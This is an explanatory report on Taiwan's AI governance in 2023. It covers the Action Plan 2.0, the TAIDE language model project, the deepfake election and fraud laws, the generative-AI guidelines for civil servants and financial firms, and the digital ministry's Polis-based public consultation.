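# Taiwan's AI governance in 2023: Action Plan 2.0 and the first rules for generative AI

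## What did Taiwan's government plan for AI in 2023, and why did it build its own language model?

In 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Taiwan's government made its first policies for generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request. It adopted a four-year AI plan and began building its own language model. It also tightened election law against deepfakes (synthetic or altered sound or images that show a person saying or doing something they did not), set rules for civil servants and financial firms, consulted the public, and opened a centre to test AI models. The government promised a draft general AI law for that September, but parliament did not pass the law until the end of 2025.

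Several public bodies shared this work. The Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, is headed by the premier; it approves national plans and sends bills to the Legislative Yuan, the parliament. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), a cabinet-level science body, ran the language model project and wrote the first draft of the AI law. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA), created in August 2022 and led by Audrey Tang in 2023, was responsible for government data and for testing AI. The Financial Supervisory Commission (FSC) regulates banks, insurers and securities firms. Much of what outsiders know about the language model comes from the Control Yuan, the branch of government that investigates failures in the others. Its *調查報告* ("investigation report") of April 2025 examined the project's data, staff and prospects in detail.

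### Action Plan 2.0

Taiwan's first AI plan ran from 2018 to 2021, before ChatGPT appeared. According to AI Taiwan's *Executive Yuan announces artificial intelligence plan*, a newspaper report on the government's AI portal, the plan received NT$40 billion and trained 33,000 people for AI-related work. Officials also said that it had contributed to 48.7 percent of companies deploying AI, and they credited it with a Microsoft research centre, a Google training initiative and a chip-design centre that the American firm Synopsys opened in Hsinchu. The company figure is weaker evidence of the plan's effect than the number of people trained, because it comes without a starting point and many firms would have bought AI tools anyway.

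Sources give different dates for the approval of the successor, the Taiwan AI Action Plan 2.0 for 2023 to 2026. MODA says the Executive Yuan approved it in February 2023. *Taiwan's AI Action Plan 2.0* (2023), a blog post, says the plan was unveiled on 7 April. The June date found elsewhere comes from 3 June, when the cabinet's Office of Science and Technology Policy presented the plan to the press, so it is too late for the approval. MODA is a more reliable source than the blog, but its account is a retrospective summary, so the safest dating is between February and early April.

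MODA lists the plan's five tasks as developing talent, deepening technology and industry, improving the operating environment, raising Taiwan's international influence, and responding to social and humanistic questions. The plan's main target was an AI industry worth more than NT$250 billion (US$8.16 billion). Officials also hoped that AI would ease labour shortages, help care for an ageing population and cut greenhouse gas emissions.

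Governance took up less of the plan. According to AI Taiwan, MODA was to set up an AI evaluation centre, and the Executive Yuan was to present a draft basic law on AI in September. Further laws would follow as AI spread into medicine, finance and transport. The office also committed to studying how AI was changing jobs, and ministries were already meeting about AI-generated content, including how the existing broadcasting acts would apply to it on television. MODA opened its centre in December 2023, but the draft law missed its September deadline.

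On this evidence, the plan was mainly industrial policy. Its one headline number measured industry value, and four of its five tasks concerned skills, business conditions or Taiwan's standing abroad. The government also committed to governance measures, one of them with a deadline, but these were largely promises to make rules later, and none restricted what a company could do in 2023.

The NT$250 billion target is hard to assess, even with the plan due to end in December 2026, because later governments' programmes replaced it with larger targets for different measures. In September 2024 the Executive Yuan adopted a plan for five "trusted industries", which aimed to raise the output of AI, software, cybersecurity and the rest of the digital economy above NT$1 trillion by 2026. The "Ten Major AI Infrastructure Projects" followed ten months later, with a goal of more than NT$15 trillion in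 economic value by 2040, as reported in the Taipei Times' *Taiwan plans AI projects to give economy a boost* (2025). The training goal also grew, with Premier Cho Jung-tai speaking of 200,000 people with AI skills within eight years, according to Taiwan Today's *Premier Cho pledges to employ AI in government* (2024). In May 2026 the cabinet announced a national AI strategy committee and what Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to establish national AI strategy committee* (2026) described as the country's first AI development blueprint, although the government had already issued two AI action plans.

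Action Plan 2.0 included better data governance, so that data could circulate and be reused. The first plan had already identified poor access to data as an obstacle for Taiwanese AI. But the Control Yuan found that in February 2025 MODA was still drafting a bill on the subject and had not sent it to the cabinet, a delay that affected the language model most.

### Why ChatGPT worried officials

A large language model learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Its answers about a place depend heavily on what that text contains about the place. People in Taiwan write Mandarin in traditional characters, while people in mainland China use simplified characters and produce far more text.

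The NSTC estimated that simplified Chinese made up no more than 2 percent of the data behind OpenAI's models and traditional Chinese less than 0.1 percent. Lee Yuh-jye, a researcher at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, and the chief convener of the government's project, estimated that about one hundredth of the Chinese text was Taiwanese. Both estimates came from outside OpenAI, but both suggest that Taiwanese text was a small part of the Chinese data. Officials feared that a Taiwanese user who asked a question in Chinese would get an answer that used mainland vocabulary, referred to mainland institutions or reflected a mainland view of Taiwan. Chien Li-feng, an industry member of a cabinet advisory group, worried instead that ChatGPT's Chinese answers drew on English material and would slowly Americanise its users. Both concerns appear in the Control Yuan's file, and both are reasons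 to use more Taiwanese text.

Confidentiality was another reason. Chuang and Chen reported in *Taiwan develops AI model matching GPT 3.5, geared towards enterprise use* that Wu Tsung-tsong, then the NSTC's minister, said some data and content were not suitable for ChatGPT. An agency or bank that sends a document to a foreign chatbot passes its contents to a company abroad, which it can avoid by running a model on its own machines.

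### How the team built TAIDE

The NSTC announced its plan for a language model in February 2023. On 28 March it opened the Taiwan AI Center of Excellence, an office meant to coordinate the government's work on AI rules, train specialists and act as the contact point for international projects. The center's head, Tsai Zse-hong, told the Taipei Times that a team to gather suitable data for the council's "Taiwanese ChatGPT" was nearly in place, and that Taiwania 2, a public supercomputer with more than 2,000 graphics processors, should be able to handle the work.

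The project formally began on 27 April under the name Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine, or TAIDE. University researchers developed the model. The National Center for High-performance Computing (NCHC) supplied computing power, a sister institute collected the training text, and MODA was to evaluate the results.

Training a large model from scratch costs far more than Taiwan proposed to spend, so the team started with Llama, a family of models that Meta lets others download and modify. Llama models already have a general command of language, and the team's task was to adapt one to Taiwan.

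The team first expanded the model's vocabulary. A model reads text as tokens from a fixed list, and Meta's list served mainly English. A Chinese character missing from the list is split into several fragments, which slows the model and makes Chinese harder for it to learn. The team added 24,720 Chinese characters and common words, according to *TAIDE*, a project page by Li, a team member.

The team then continued training the model on traditional Chinese text. Li reports that this training used 41.44 billion tokens for the version built on Llama 2 and took about 1,532 hours of processing time on Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. That is roughly a day of computing on 64 chips, which is very little by the standards of a commercial laboratory.

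Finally, the team tuned the model for five office tasks: writing articles, writing letters, summarising, translating Chinese into English, and translating English into Chinese. The team also trained it to hold a conversation over several turns and to block inappropriate responses.

Unlike most models of its time, TAIDE was trained only on text that the team had permission to use. Taiwan's Intellectual Property Office had advised in June 2023 that copying protected works for training requires the owner's consent unless a fair-use exception applies, and that courts would decide case by case. The team preferred to ask for permission rather than rely on fair use. Taiwan Panorama's *TAIDE* (2026) lists sources including the Central News Agency, the Public Television Service, ministries, legislative databases and online dictionaries.

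Asking for text was slow. The Control Yuan counted only 58 public-sector datasets in the training material. Two of them, a finance ministry glossary and a list of sights in Tainan, were available in full on the government's open data platform. Most open government data consists of statistics and lists, from which a model learns little about prose. Agencies often did not own the text on their websites, because contractors had written it. Four of 186 agency websites had waived copyright entirely. MODA offered the team about 1,692 datasets after a meeting in August 2023, but the team used none of them, and the ministry did not know this. The Central News Agency, a public body, charged for its text, while the private news site ETtoday provided its text for free.

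The first public demonstration, on 14 June 2023, used a model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. According to the NSTC's *Industry, government and academia gathered to witness the release* (2023), this version used Meta's original LLaMA. TAIDE's timeline lists Llama 2, but Meta had not yet released it. The council reported good results in summarising, translating and writing, and promised a 13-billion-parameter model by the end of the year.

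TAIDE-LX-7B was released to the public on 15 April 2024, later than the council had hoped, and was free for commercial use. More than 6,000 people downloaded it in under half a month, according to NCHC's *TAIDE has achieved success in one year* (2024). The 13-billion-parameter model could be used only for research.

### How good was it?

In May 2024 the NSTC told the cabinet that both TAIDE models gave results comparable to ChatGPT 3.5 in tasks such as translation, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan-developed generative AI system to expand applications* (2024). The article gives no scores, and OpenAI had released the newer GPT-4 more than a year earlier. In November 2024 the council said its 8-billion-parameter model came close to Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the five office tasks. Both comparisons come from the council, which funded TAIDE, and cover tasks for which the team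 had tuned the model.

*TAIWAN-LLM* (Lin and Chen, 2023), an academic project from the same period, provides firmer evidence. Lin and Chen applied a similar method to Llama 2 at National Taiwan University. They continued its training on 35.1 billion tokens of Taiwanese text, adjusting the model to maximise the average of log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the next token y after the text x. They then tuned it on sample conversations and on answers that real users had rated positively. Nearly half of the Taiwanese text came from social media, which TAIDE's permission rule would have made difficult to use. They tested the model on seven traditional Chinese benchmarks. The scores for two of them appear below, with the average for all seven.

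| Model | Average of seven tests | General and Taiwanese knowledge (TTQA) | Problem-solving (TMMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan-LLM, 13 billion parameters | 53.99% | 70.87% | 39.04% |
| The same without the continued training | 46.75% | 56.31% | 36.28% |
| Llama 2 chat, 13 billion parameters | 34.06% | 59.22% | 35.36% |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 53.96% | 55.34% | 55.61% |
| GPT-4 | 58.03% | 53.40% | 60.48% |

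So a small adapted model could match GPT-3.5 on average, which makes the NSTC's statement about TAIDE believable. But the Taiwanese model's results were uneven, as it led on local knowledge and trailed badly on problem-solving. Even that lead calls for some caution, because Meta's unadapted Llama 2 also beat GPT-4 on the knowledge test, which suggests that the test is a rough measure.

In one of the paper's examples, ChatGPT was asked where "NTU" is and gave the address of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, while Taiwan-LLM gave National Taiwan University in Taipei. In another, ChatGPT took "22K" for a grade of gold, but in Taiwan it is shorthand for the low starting salary of graduates, NT$22,000 a month. Lin and Chen also found that adding about 9 billion tokens of traditional Chinese web pages to the training data lowered the larger model's average score to 46.11 percent.

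### The Academia Sinica model

In October 2023 a different model made the kind of mistakes officials had feared. Researchers at Academia Sinica had put a trial version of CKIP-Llama-2-7b, another adaptation of Llama 2, on the web. Users soon found that it gave the date of National Day as 1 October, mainland China's national day, instead of 10 October, when Taiwan celebrates it. Ting and Chung (2023) reported in *Local AI taken offline after China mix-up* that it gave the national anthem as the mainland's March of the Volunteers. Global Voices adds that it named Xi Jinping as the country's leader. When one user asked who had made it, it answered that two laboratories in Shanghai had. The Central News Agency published this answer, and 徐 repeated it in Chinese state media in *环球时报记者亲测发现:台“自研”人工智能显示台湾属于中国*. The academy took the model down on 9 October, three days after it went online.

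Academia Sinica said that individual researchers had built the model for tasks such as analysing people and events of the Ming and Qing dynasties, and that it had no connection with TAIDE. It also blamed "hallucination", the tendency of language models to make things up. That last explanation is not very convincing, because the researchers had tuned the model partly on mainland Chinese instruction data after converting the simplified characters to traditional ones. The conversion didn't change the content, so the model reproduced mainland answers in traditional characters.

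The data added to Llama 2 caused the trouble. The episode did not show that the foreign base model was at fault, since TAIDE used it too. TAIDE's slow collection of licensed local text was a reasonable protection against this problem. The episode also strengthened the political case for a national corpus. Even Sean Liao, a politician from the China-friendly Kuomintang, said that mainland data entering Taiwan's systems unnoticed was a greater risk than TikTok. The Control Yuan opened its own inquiry because of the affair.

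### Objections, and what became of TAIDE

In May 2023, before TAIDE's first demonstration, Taiwan's National Audit Office passed on complaints that the project lacked funds, computing power and a clear operating model, and that its data fell far short of what foreign models had. Wu Tsung-tsong conceded that the budget, which the Taipei Times put at NT$2 billion to NT$3 billion, was smaller than other countries', but called the result a significant achievement. Some companies agreed, including E.Sun Financial, a large bank group, which had estimated that developing its own system would take more than a year.

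The staff cuts are harder to defend. Between the project's first and second phases, the number of full-time engineers fell from six to two and the number of part-time researchers from 32 to 22. The Control Yuan saw no justification for cutting staff while the government was calling AI a strategic technology.

Others objected to building on a foreign model. Hou Yi-hsiu, then secretary-general of the foundation behind the Taiwan AI Academy, compared it to teaching a foreign student, who will keep an accent however long the lessons last. The table above only partly supports this comparison. Continued training raised Taiwan-LLM's average by seven points, but an adapted model inherits its base model's weakness at reasoning as well as its strengths. Relying on foreign models also leaves Taiwan dependent on foreign companies continuing to publish them. Lee Yuh-jye answered that Taiwan might not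 be able to compete with the big engines at first, but that people would at least have a choice if it had its own.

Meta announced Llama 3 on 19 April 2024, four days after the release of TAIDE-LX-7B. The TAIDE team trained and tested a new version based on Llama 3 in four days and published it on 29 April. This speed shows the advantage of adapting other people's models, since most of the work carries over to a new one. The *Key Research and Development Activities Timeline* lists a later version based on Llama 3.1 in February 2025, a switch from Meta's models to Google's Gemma 3 in August 2025, and an improved Gemma version with more Taiwanese material in February 2026.

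TAIDE kept up technically, but ministries, banks and hospitals were buying ready-made AI services that required no machines or engineers of their own. The Control Yuan warned that low use could marginalise TAIDE. The NSTC answered that it had never meant to compete with commercial models. Chang Chau-lyan, the head of the NCHC, likewise told Taiwan Panorama that a Taiwanese ChatGPT "was never the idea", a claim that is hard to reconcile with how the project's backers talked in March 2023. Developers did use TAIDE to build a farming knowledge search and a chatbot for practising Taiwanese Hokkien, and 22 of the 60 firms that used MODA's shared computing power in 2024 chose it as their base model.

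Under a later minister, Wu Cheng-wen, the NSTC dropped earlier doubts about the project. It formed a task force to lead development of a multimodal foundation model, a general-purpose model that handles images or sound as well as text, according to Chuang's *NSTC forms task force to lead Taiwan's multimodal AI foundation model development*. In June 2026 the NCHC opened a scheme that offers companies computing power, tools and training to build on TAIDE, according to CNA's *國研院國網中心推AI賦能方案與工作坊 助創新應用推進* (2026).

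In September 2026 MODA published a test of 188 models on Taiwan's language, society and values, with questions from university entrance exams and on matters where Taiwan's parties agree with each other but not with Beijing. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took the first three places, according to 吳 (2026), in *數發部台灣主權AI評測出爐 本土模型「雅婷智慧」奪第4*. Yating, a private Taiwanese model, came fourth with 30 billion parameters, against more than a trillion for each of the leaders. The best foreign models had evidently learned a great deal about Taiwan, which weakens the argument officials made in 2023 that foreign models lacked this knowledge. The case for a local model now rests more on cost and control over where data goes, and a small model that runs on local machines can still help with both.

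The government has also begun to address the data shortage. In December 2025 MODA opened a public training corpus with cleared rights. It grew from 600 million to 6.5 billion tokens in a year, with contributions from more than 200 agencies, according to 報新聞's *台灣主權AI語料庫近一年成長逾10倍 規模達65億Tokens* (2026). The corpus is still less than a sixth the size of the text TAIDE used in 2024, and more than half of it is environment ministry research on water quality, climate and environmental protection.

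## What did the 2023 rules on deepfakes, civil servants and finance require?

In 2023, parliament, the cabinet and the financial regulator (the FSC) wrote rules for how people could use AI. The election amendments of May 2023 were binding law, with fines for platforms and prison terms for people who spread deepfakes. The cabinet's guidelines for civil servants and the FSC's principles for financial firms were guidance and created no penalties of their own. However, an official who gave a state secret to a chatbot, or a bank that misused customers' data, could still face punishment under older laws.

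### Deepfakes in elections

The Legislative Yuan passed Taiwan's first election rules on deepfakes on 26 May 2023, less than eight months before the presidential and legislative elections of 13 January 2024. The rules were part of amendments to Taiwan's two election laws, one for the president and vice president and the other for all other elected offices. Taiwan News (2023) focused on another part of the amendments, a ban on candidates with convictions for organised crime, drugs or national security offences.

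Under the presidential election act, a deepfake is a computer-made or similar product that shows a person's false words or actions and is convincing enough for others to believe. An obvious parody falls outside this definition, as does a fake picture of a burning building. The procedure for removing a deepfake has four steps:

1. The person shown in the recording applies to the police, fills in a form and pays a fee. Only candidates, prospective candidates, politicians facing a recall vote and the lead proposers of a recall may apply. In an election, they may do so from its official announcement until the day before the vote.
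2. The police examine the recording. The act sets no deadline for this.
3. If the police find that it is a deepfake, the applicant sends their findings and a written request to the broadcaster or platform, with a copy to the election commission.
4. Within two days of receiving the request, a broadcaster must stop showing the recording and a platform must remove it or restrict access to it. Both must also keep the recording and details of who paid to publish it for six months, or longer if there is a lawsuit.

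The government's explanatory notes to the bill define a prospective candidate as someone who has the Control Yuan's permission to open an account for political donations. The Taipei Times (2022) reported that an earlier draft would have let police ask platforms to take deepfakes down. The final law leaves this request to the candidate.

The penalties differ for platforms and for the people who spread a deepfake:

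| Conduct | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Spreading harmful falsehoods to affect an election or recall | Up to 5 years in prison |
| Doing so with a deepfake of a candidate or a person involved in a recall | Up to 7 years |
| Doing either for profit | Up to one and a half times the term above, and a possible fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million |
| Failing to remove a deepfake within two days of a valid request | NT$200,000 to NT$10 million, with further fines if it stays up |
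| Failing to keep the required records | NT$200,000 to NT$2 million, or twice the price of the advertisement |

The five-year offence already existed, and the amendments added the seven-year one. The Supreme Prosecutors Office's guide for prosecutors, *AI生成或深度偽造（Deepfake）影音、圖片、文字妨害選舉公正性案例研究* (2023), explained that voters find a deepfake harder to judge than a rumour passed on by a third party, so it can do more damage. Prosecutors must prove that the person intended to affect the result and knew the content was false. They must also show a danger of harm to the public or another person, but not that harm occurred or that the candidate lost.

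The offence also applies from a later date than the removal procedure. Most courts and prosecutors count it from the registration of candidates, which for the January 2024 elections took place between 20 and 24 November 2023. The law can also be read as applying only from the start of the official campaign, which was 16 December for the presidency and 3 January for parliament. The prosecutors' guide favours the earlier date because the later one would give offenders weeks of immunity. On either reading, someone could spread a deepfake of a likely candidate in the summer without committing this offence.

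The first well-known case came before the new removal procedure was available, because the election commission did not announce the election until September. In mid-August 2023, Taiwanese news organisations received an email with a 58-second recording that sounded like Ko Wen-je, the presidential candidate of the Taiwan People's Party. The voice claimed that people could collect 800 dollars each for turning out to support his rival, Vice President William Lai. Ko's party immediately called the recording a fake and reported it. The justice ministry's Investigation Bureau announced its findings on 25 August, according to the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *2024選舉查證筆記第一集* (2023).

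### How long could removal take?

Suppose a fake recording of a presidential candidate appears on Sunday 7 January 2024. She applies to the police on Monday for an examination, which they finish on Wednesday, and she sends their findings to the platform on Thursday. Taiwan's administrative law normally doesn't count the day of receipt as part of the two-day period, and the election act doesn't extend deadlines that fall on a weekend. The platform therefore has until the end of Saturday, polling day, to act.

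So the recording could stay online all through the last week without the platform breaking the law, even though the police worked quickly. If they took ten days, about as long as the Investigation Bureau needed for the Ko recording, their findings would arrive after the election. A platform may remove the recording earlier under its own rules.

The bureau told the public in September 2023 that it could detect deepfakes and remove them from the web within 48 hours, according to FTV News' *Investigation Bureau cracks down on deepfakes ahead of 2024 election* (2023). This was optimistic, because under the statutory procedure the platform's two days begin only after the examination. The procedure is least useful between seven and three days before the vote, when prosecutors expected disinformation to rise sharply, according to Chien's *Bureaus to be on disinformation alert*.

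Ordinary citizens cannot use the procedure, but they can report a suspected deepfake to the Criminal Investigation Bureau or the Investigation Bureau. The bureau may pass the report to the platform, which then applies its own rules, with no two-day limit. It may also ask the Taiwan Network Information Center, which manages the island's internet domain names, to block a website's address.

### The January 2024 election and the objections

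Deepfakes played a smaller part in the campaign than many people had feared. Less than a month before the vote, Wei-Ping Li's fact-checking article *Seeing is not believing* reported a few probable deepfakes of candidates and invented events. Most false video and audio still used older methods, such as edited pictures and real footage in a misleading context. The law may have deterred some people, but the older methods were also cheaper and easier, so the small number of deepfakes is weak evidence that the law worked.

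The Investigation Bureau used the law as a warning when a video appeared to show Lai praising the opposition parties. It called the video a deepfake and said that spreading such clips of presidential candidates broke the election act, according to the Taipei Times' *Police probe ‘deepfake’ blackmail scam*. The bureau's statement went further than the act, under which a person who shares a clip honestly believing it is real commits no offence.

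Criminal penalties for political speech are controversial. The Future of Free Speech (2023), in a report on Taiwan, cited the election law as an example of the state punishing even high-value political speech. The requirements of intent and knowledge partly address this objection. The removal procedure has weaker protections, since no court approves a request and the person who posted the recording has no right to be heard before it is removed. Under the act, a platform also risks a large fine for leaving a deepfake up but no fine for removing too much.

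The police examination is both the main safeguard and the main cause of delay. Without it, a politician could have a genuine but embarrassing recording removed by calling it a fake. On 3 January 2024, ten days before the vote, the legislator Lo Chih-cheng said that a sex video circulating online was a deepfake of him, according to Focus Taiwan's *DPP lawmaker claims to have fallen victim to deep fake porn* (2024). Under the act, his statement alone did not oblige any platform to remove it. Speeding up the procedure would require either relying more on such statements or giving the police enough staff and equipment to examine recordings within hours.

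An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2023) instead called on agencies and parties to prepare a public response to a fake released on the eve of the vote. Only a quick and credible denial can work in time against a fake released that late. The article recalled a fake audio tape used to accuse a mayor of Kaohsiung of an affair before an election that he lost.

In June 2026, ahead of local elections late that year, prosecutors ordered every district office to set up a centre for major disinformation, which could publish corrections and contact platforms directly, according to the Central News Agency's *Taiwan to Set Up Deepfake Response Centers for Year-End Local Elections* (2026). Candidates still had to request and pay for the police examination themselves. A month later, the lawmaker Hsu Hsin-ying warned that forensic tools were concentrated in central agencies and that local police could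 not handle a surge of cases, as summarised in the OECD's *Concerns Over AI Deepfake Detection Capacity Ahead of Taiwan Elections* (2026). The law has barely changed, and the July 2026 text of the election act for other public offices still contains the same procedure, two-day limit and penalties.

### Deepfakes in fraud and defamation

On 16 May 2023, ten days before it amended the election laws, parliament amended the Criminal Code to make it a form of aggravated fraud to deceive people with computer-generated voices, images or electronic records. *Legislature passes stiffer jail, fine for deepfake fraud* (Shan) reports a maximum penalty of seven years in prison and a fine of NT$1 million. The provision applies all year and protects anyone, but only against fraud. A fake video that damages a candidate without cheating anyone out of money or property falls under the election laws instead.

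The fraud provision covers more than fake videos of celebrities. In a 2024 case, the New Taipei District Court used it to sentence a man to 16 months for a fraud that combined false computer-made records with the impersonation of an official (*臺灣新北地方法院刑事判決113年度訴字第777號*).

Audrey Tang has said that deepfake impersonation scams fell by more than 94 percent in 2025. Tang credited a 2024 law, apparently the anti-fraud act that imposed duties on online advertising platforms, rather than the longer prison sentences introduced in 2023. Tang is a former minister who supported the government's approach, and changes in how people report scams could explain some of the fall. Still, checks on advertisers would plausibly do more than longer sentences, because many fraudsters work abroad, where Taiwanese police cannot easily arrest them.

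In January 2026 the cabinet proposed extending the Criminal Code again. According to the Taipei Times, the bill would set prison terms of up to two years for public insults made with deepfakes or by other online means, and up to three years for spreading damaging claims by the same means. It would protect private citizens as well as politicians, at any time of year. But it would also raise the penalties for online insults that involve no AI, so the free-speech objection to it is stronger than the one to the election law.

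### Guidelines for civil servants

The NSTC wrote the rules for civil servants. It released a draft for consultation in July 2023, and the Executive Yuan (Taiwan's cabinet) approved the final version on 31 August. Sources give either September or October as the date the guidelines took effect. October is the better date because the Executive Yuan sent them to its agencies by official letter on 3 October. The September dates probably come from the August approval.

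The guidelines cover ministries and other agencies under the Executive Yuan. They have ten points:

1. Agencies should use generative AI to work more efficiently while avoiding risks to security, human rights, privacy, ethics and the law.
2. The official in charge makes the final judgement on anything the AI produces. AI may not replace that person's own thinking, creativity or contact with people.
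3. Officials must write confidential documents themselves and may not use generative AI for them. This covers both state secrets and ordinary official secrets.
4. Officials may not enter confidential information, personal data or anything their agency has not agreed to publish. They also may not ask questions that could touch on such matters. An exception covers closed models that run on local machines, once the agency has confirmed that the system is secure.
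5. Agencies may not rely on unchecked output as the only basis for a decision, or turn it directly into an official act.
6. Agencies should disclose their use of generative AI where appropriate.
7. Officials must follow the existing rules on information security, personal data and copyright. Agencies may add rules of their own.
8. Agencies must ask their contractors to observe the guidelines and any such additional rules.
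9. State-owned companies, public schools and government-funded foundations may apply the guidelines too.
10. Government bodies outside the Executive Yuan may use them as a model for their own rules.

For example, an official answering a citizen's complaint about a refused subsidy may ask ChatGPT for a clear way to explain the general eligibility rules, but she may not paste in the complaint, because it contains personal data. She must check the answer against the regulations, and she may not let the chatbot decide whether the refusal was correct.

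The exception for local models matters most for TAIDE. An agency that runs TAIDE on its own secure machines may enter information that it could not send to a foreign chatbot, with limits that depend on how confidential the information is. The ban on drafting confidential documents has no such exception, which is cautious and rules out one of the more obvious uses of a secure government model. An official could use a local model to search restricted material but would still have to write a confidential report without the model's help.

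The guidelines are also vague in places. Each agency decides when disclosure is "appropriate", so a citizen may never learn that a chatbot helped to write a letter. The guidelines contain no penalty, complaints procedure or duty to report on use. An official who leaks secrets can face discipline or prosecution under other laws, but one who trusts a wrong answer will probably face consequences only if someone notices the mistake. Without reports from agencies, outsiders cannot measure how much the guidelines changed daily work. The clearest effect of the guidelines was to allow officials to use generative AI for routine tasks, at a time when some employers were banning it.

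### Principles for banks, insurers and securities firms

On 17 October 2023 the FSC published six principles for the use of AI in finance. Firms should:

- set up clear governance and accountability;
- treat people fairly and keep human values at the centre;
- protect privacy and customers' rights;
- keep systems robust and secure;
- make their use of AI transparent and explainable; and
- support sustainable development.

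The eight policies that accompanied the principles were mostly tasks for the FSC and the industry's own associations, such as writing detailed guidelines, reviewing financial regulations and drawing up self-regulatory rules. The October 2023 document set out the regulator's priorities but did not specify which checks a bank should carry out on a particular system.

The FSC's guidelines of June 2024 filled this gap. They divide an AI system's life into planning and design, data collection, model building and testing, and deployment and monitoring, and explain how to apply the principles throughout. How much a firm should do depends on the risk. The firm considers whether the system serves customers directly or is important to the firm's operations, how much personal data it uses and how independently it makes decisions. It also considers how complex the system is, how many people it affects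 and how seriously, and whether those people can challenge the result. This assessment is separate from the risk classes under the later AI Basic Act.

A model that scores applicants for personal loans would rank high on most of these factors. It uses income and repayment records, it directly affects whether a customer gets credit, and a complex model may give no obvious reason for a refusal. Under the guidelines, a bank would work through roughly the following steps:

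- **Planning:** The bank names the managers responsible for the model and decides which cases a person must review.
- **Data:** Staff check whether the records cover all kinds of applicants. A model trained mainly on salaried employees may misjudge the self-employed.
- **Testing:** The bank compares error rates between groups and makes sure that staff can explain the main reasons for a score.
- **Use:** Staff watch for falling accuracy, for example after a rise in interest rates, and give rejected applicants a way to ask for a human decision.

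If an outside company supplies the model, the bank remains responsible for supervising it. The bank may also have an independent expert review a high-risk system. A tool that summarises public market news for employees would need much lighter controls, because it uses no customer data and a person reads the summary before acting on it.

The main weakness is that each firm rates the risk of its own systems. A bank that wants to avoid extra work has a reason to call a model low-risk, and it does not have to publish its assessment. The guidelines are administrative guidance, so the FSC cannot fine a firm just for departing from them. But it can inspect banks and punish poor internal controls under the Banking Act, and a bank that ignored the guidelines would find it harder to defend its controls after something went wrong. This makes the FSC's guidelines stronger in practice than the civil-service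 guidelines, which no outside inspector enforces.

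## How did the digital ministry consult the public and set out to test AI models?

In 2023 and 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry (MODA) asked the public how to govern AI, first through an online vote and two workshops and later through an assembly of about 450 citizens. Between the workshops and the assembly, it opened the AI Product and System Evaluation Center (AIEC) to test AI models. Large majorities of participants supported labelling AI content and training officials, but their views had little visible effect on the tests, which the ministry based mainly on foreign standards.

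### The partnership with the Collective Intelligence Project

AI researchers use the term "alignment problem" for the difficulty of making an AI system act as people intend. Even if a system followed instructions perfectly, someone would still have to decide whose wishes it should follow, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) concentrated on that question. In its announcement of 25 May 2023, MODA described alignment as keeping AI applications in line with the interests of the general public (Ministry of Digital Affairs, 2023).

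On that day MODA became an official partner of the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit founded in August 2022 by Divya Siddarth, formerly of Microsoft, and Saffron Huang, formerly of Google DeepMind. CIP objected that a small number of people were making decisions about AI that would affect everyone. It called its public consultations on these decisions Alignment Assemblies. MODA agreed to hold one in Taiwan, with an online dialogue in July and workshops in August. It hoped that the results would inform AI developers and the cabinet's draft AI law, but the announcement did not commit anyone to adopt them.

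The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) also worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on separate projects with American participants. According to CIP's *Alignment Assemblies*, the OpenAI project asked the US public to rank the risks of language models. In the Anthropic project, about a thousand Americans helped write a "constitution", a set of principles for an AI model's behaviour, and Anthropic trained a model on it. The Taiwanese assembly asked how government policy and the Ideathon, a MODA competition for ideas about the future, should respond to generative AI.

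### How Polis finds agreement

The online stage used Polis, a tool that lets people write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. They cannot reply to statements, which makes quarrels harder to start. Polis stores the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. In the invented example below, 1 means agree and −1 means disagree. A pass would count as 0.

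| Voter | A: Allow AI images in the competition | B: Make entrants say how they used AI | C: Give prizes only to human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Polis then groups people who vote alike. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, reduces the many columns to a two-dimensional map, and a clustering method sorts people who are close together on the map into groups. If it sorts these five voters into two groups, voters 1 to 3 form one and voters 4 and 5 the other.

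Finally, Polis scores each statement for "group-informed consensus". For each group it calculates

(A + 1) / (N + 2)

where A is the number of members who agree with the statement and N is the number who voted on it, including passes. It then multiplies the results for all the groups. The added 1 and 2 stop a statement with only a few votes from getting a perfect score.

Statements A and B each have the support of three voters out of five, but their scores differ:

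- **Statement A:** All three members of the first group agree and neither member of the second does, so the score is 4/5 × 1/4 = 0.20.
- **Statement B:** Two of the three agree in the first group and one of the two in the second, so the score is 3/5 × 2/4 = 0.30.

Statement B ranks higher because it has support in both groups. A large group cannot push a statement to the top on its own.

Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, explained the method to OpenAI staff in 2023, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with OpenAI*. Tang said that 10,000 people who all voted the same way would count as a single point and could not make a minority group disappear. This is roughly true of the score, which gives each group one factor regardless of its size, but enough identical accounts could still change how Polis divides voters into groups.

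OpenAI's Arka Dhar raised the harder problem that people agree easily on vague statements but divide over detailed ones. Tang answered that organisers should supply some careful statements at the start and run the vote for three or four weeks so that people have time to refine their own.

### The online vote of 2023

By 1 August 2023, 403 people had cast 8,591 votes on 126 statements. The average participant voted on about 21 statements, a sixth of the total. Polis placed 260 of them in three groups. It normally leaves out people who have cast only a few votes, which probably explains why the other 143 weren't grouped. One group cared most about human contact and expected AI to change some things, another was fairly neutral, and the third was optimistic about AI tools.

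These are some of the results from the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *moda 官網 CIP 資訊*, the Chinese draft of its report:

| Statement | Result | Voters |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content should label its sources | 95% agree | 145 |
| Civil servants should receive training before using AI at work | 92% agree | 166 |
| AI can lighten officials' work, but the government must consider how to prevent leaks | 87% agree | 165 |
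| AI works should have a separate prize | 66% agree, 15% disagree | 48 |
| Things made by humans mean more than things made by AI | 60% agree, 20% disagree | 163 |
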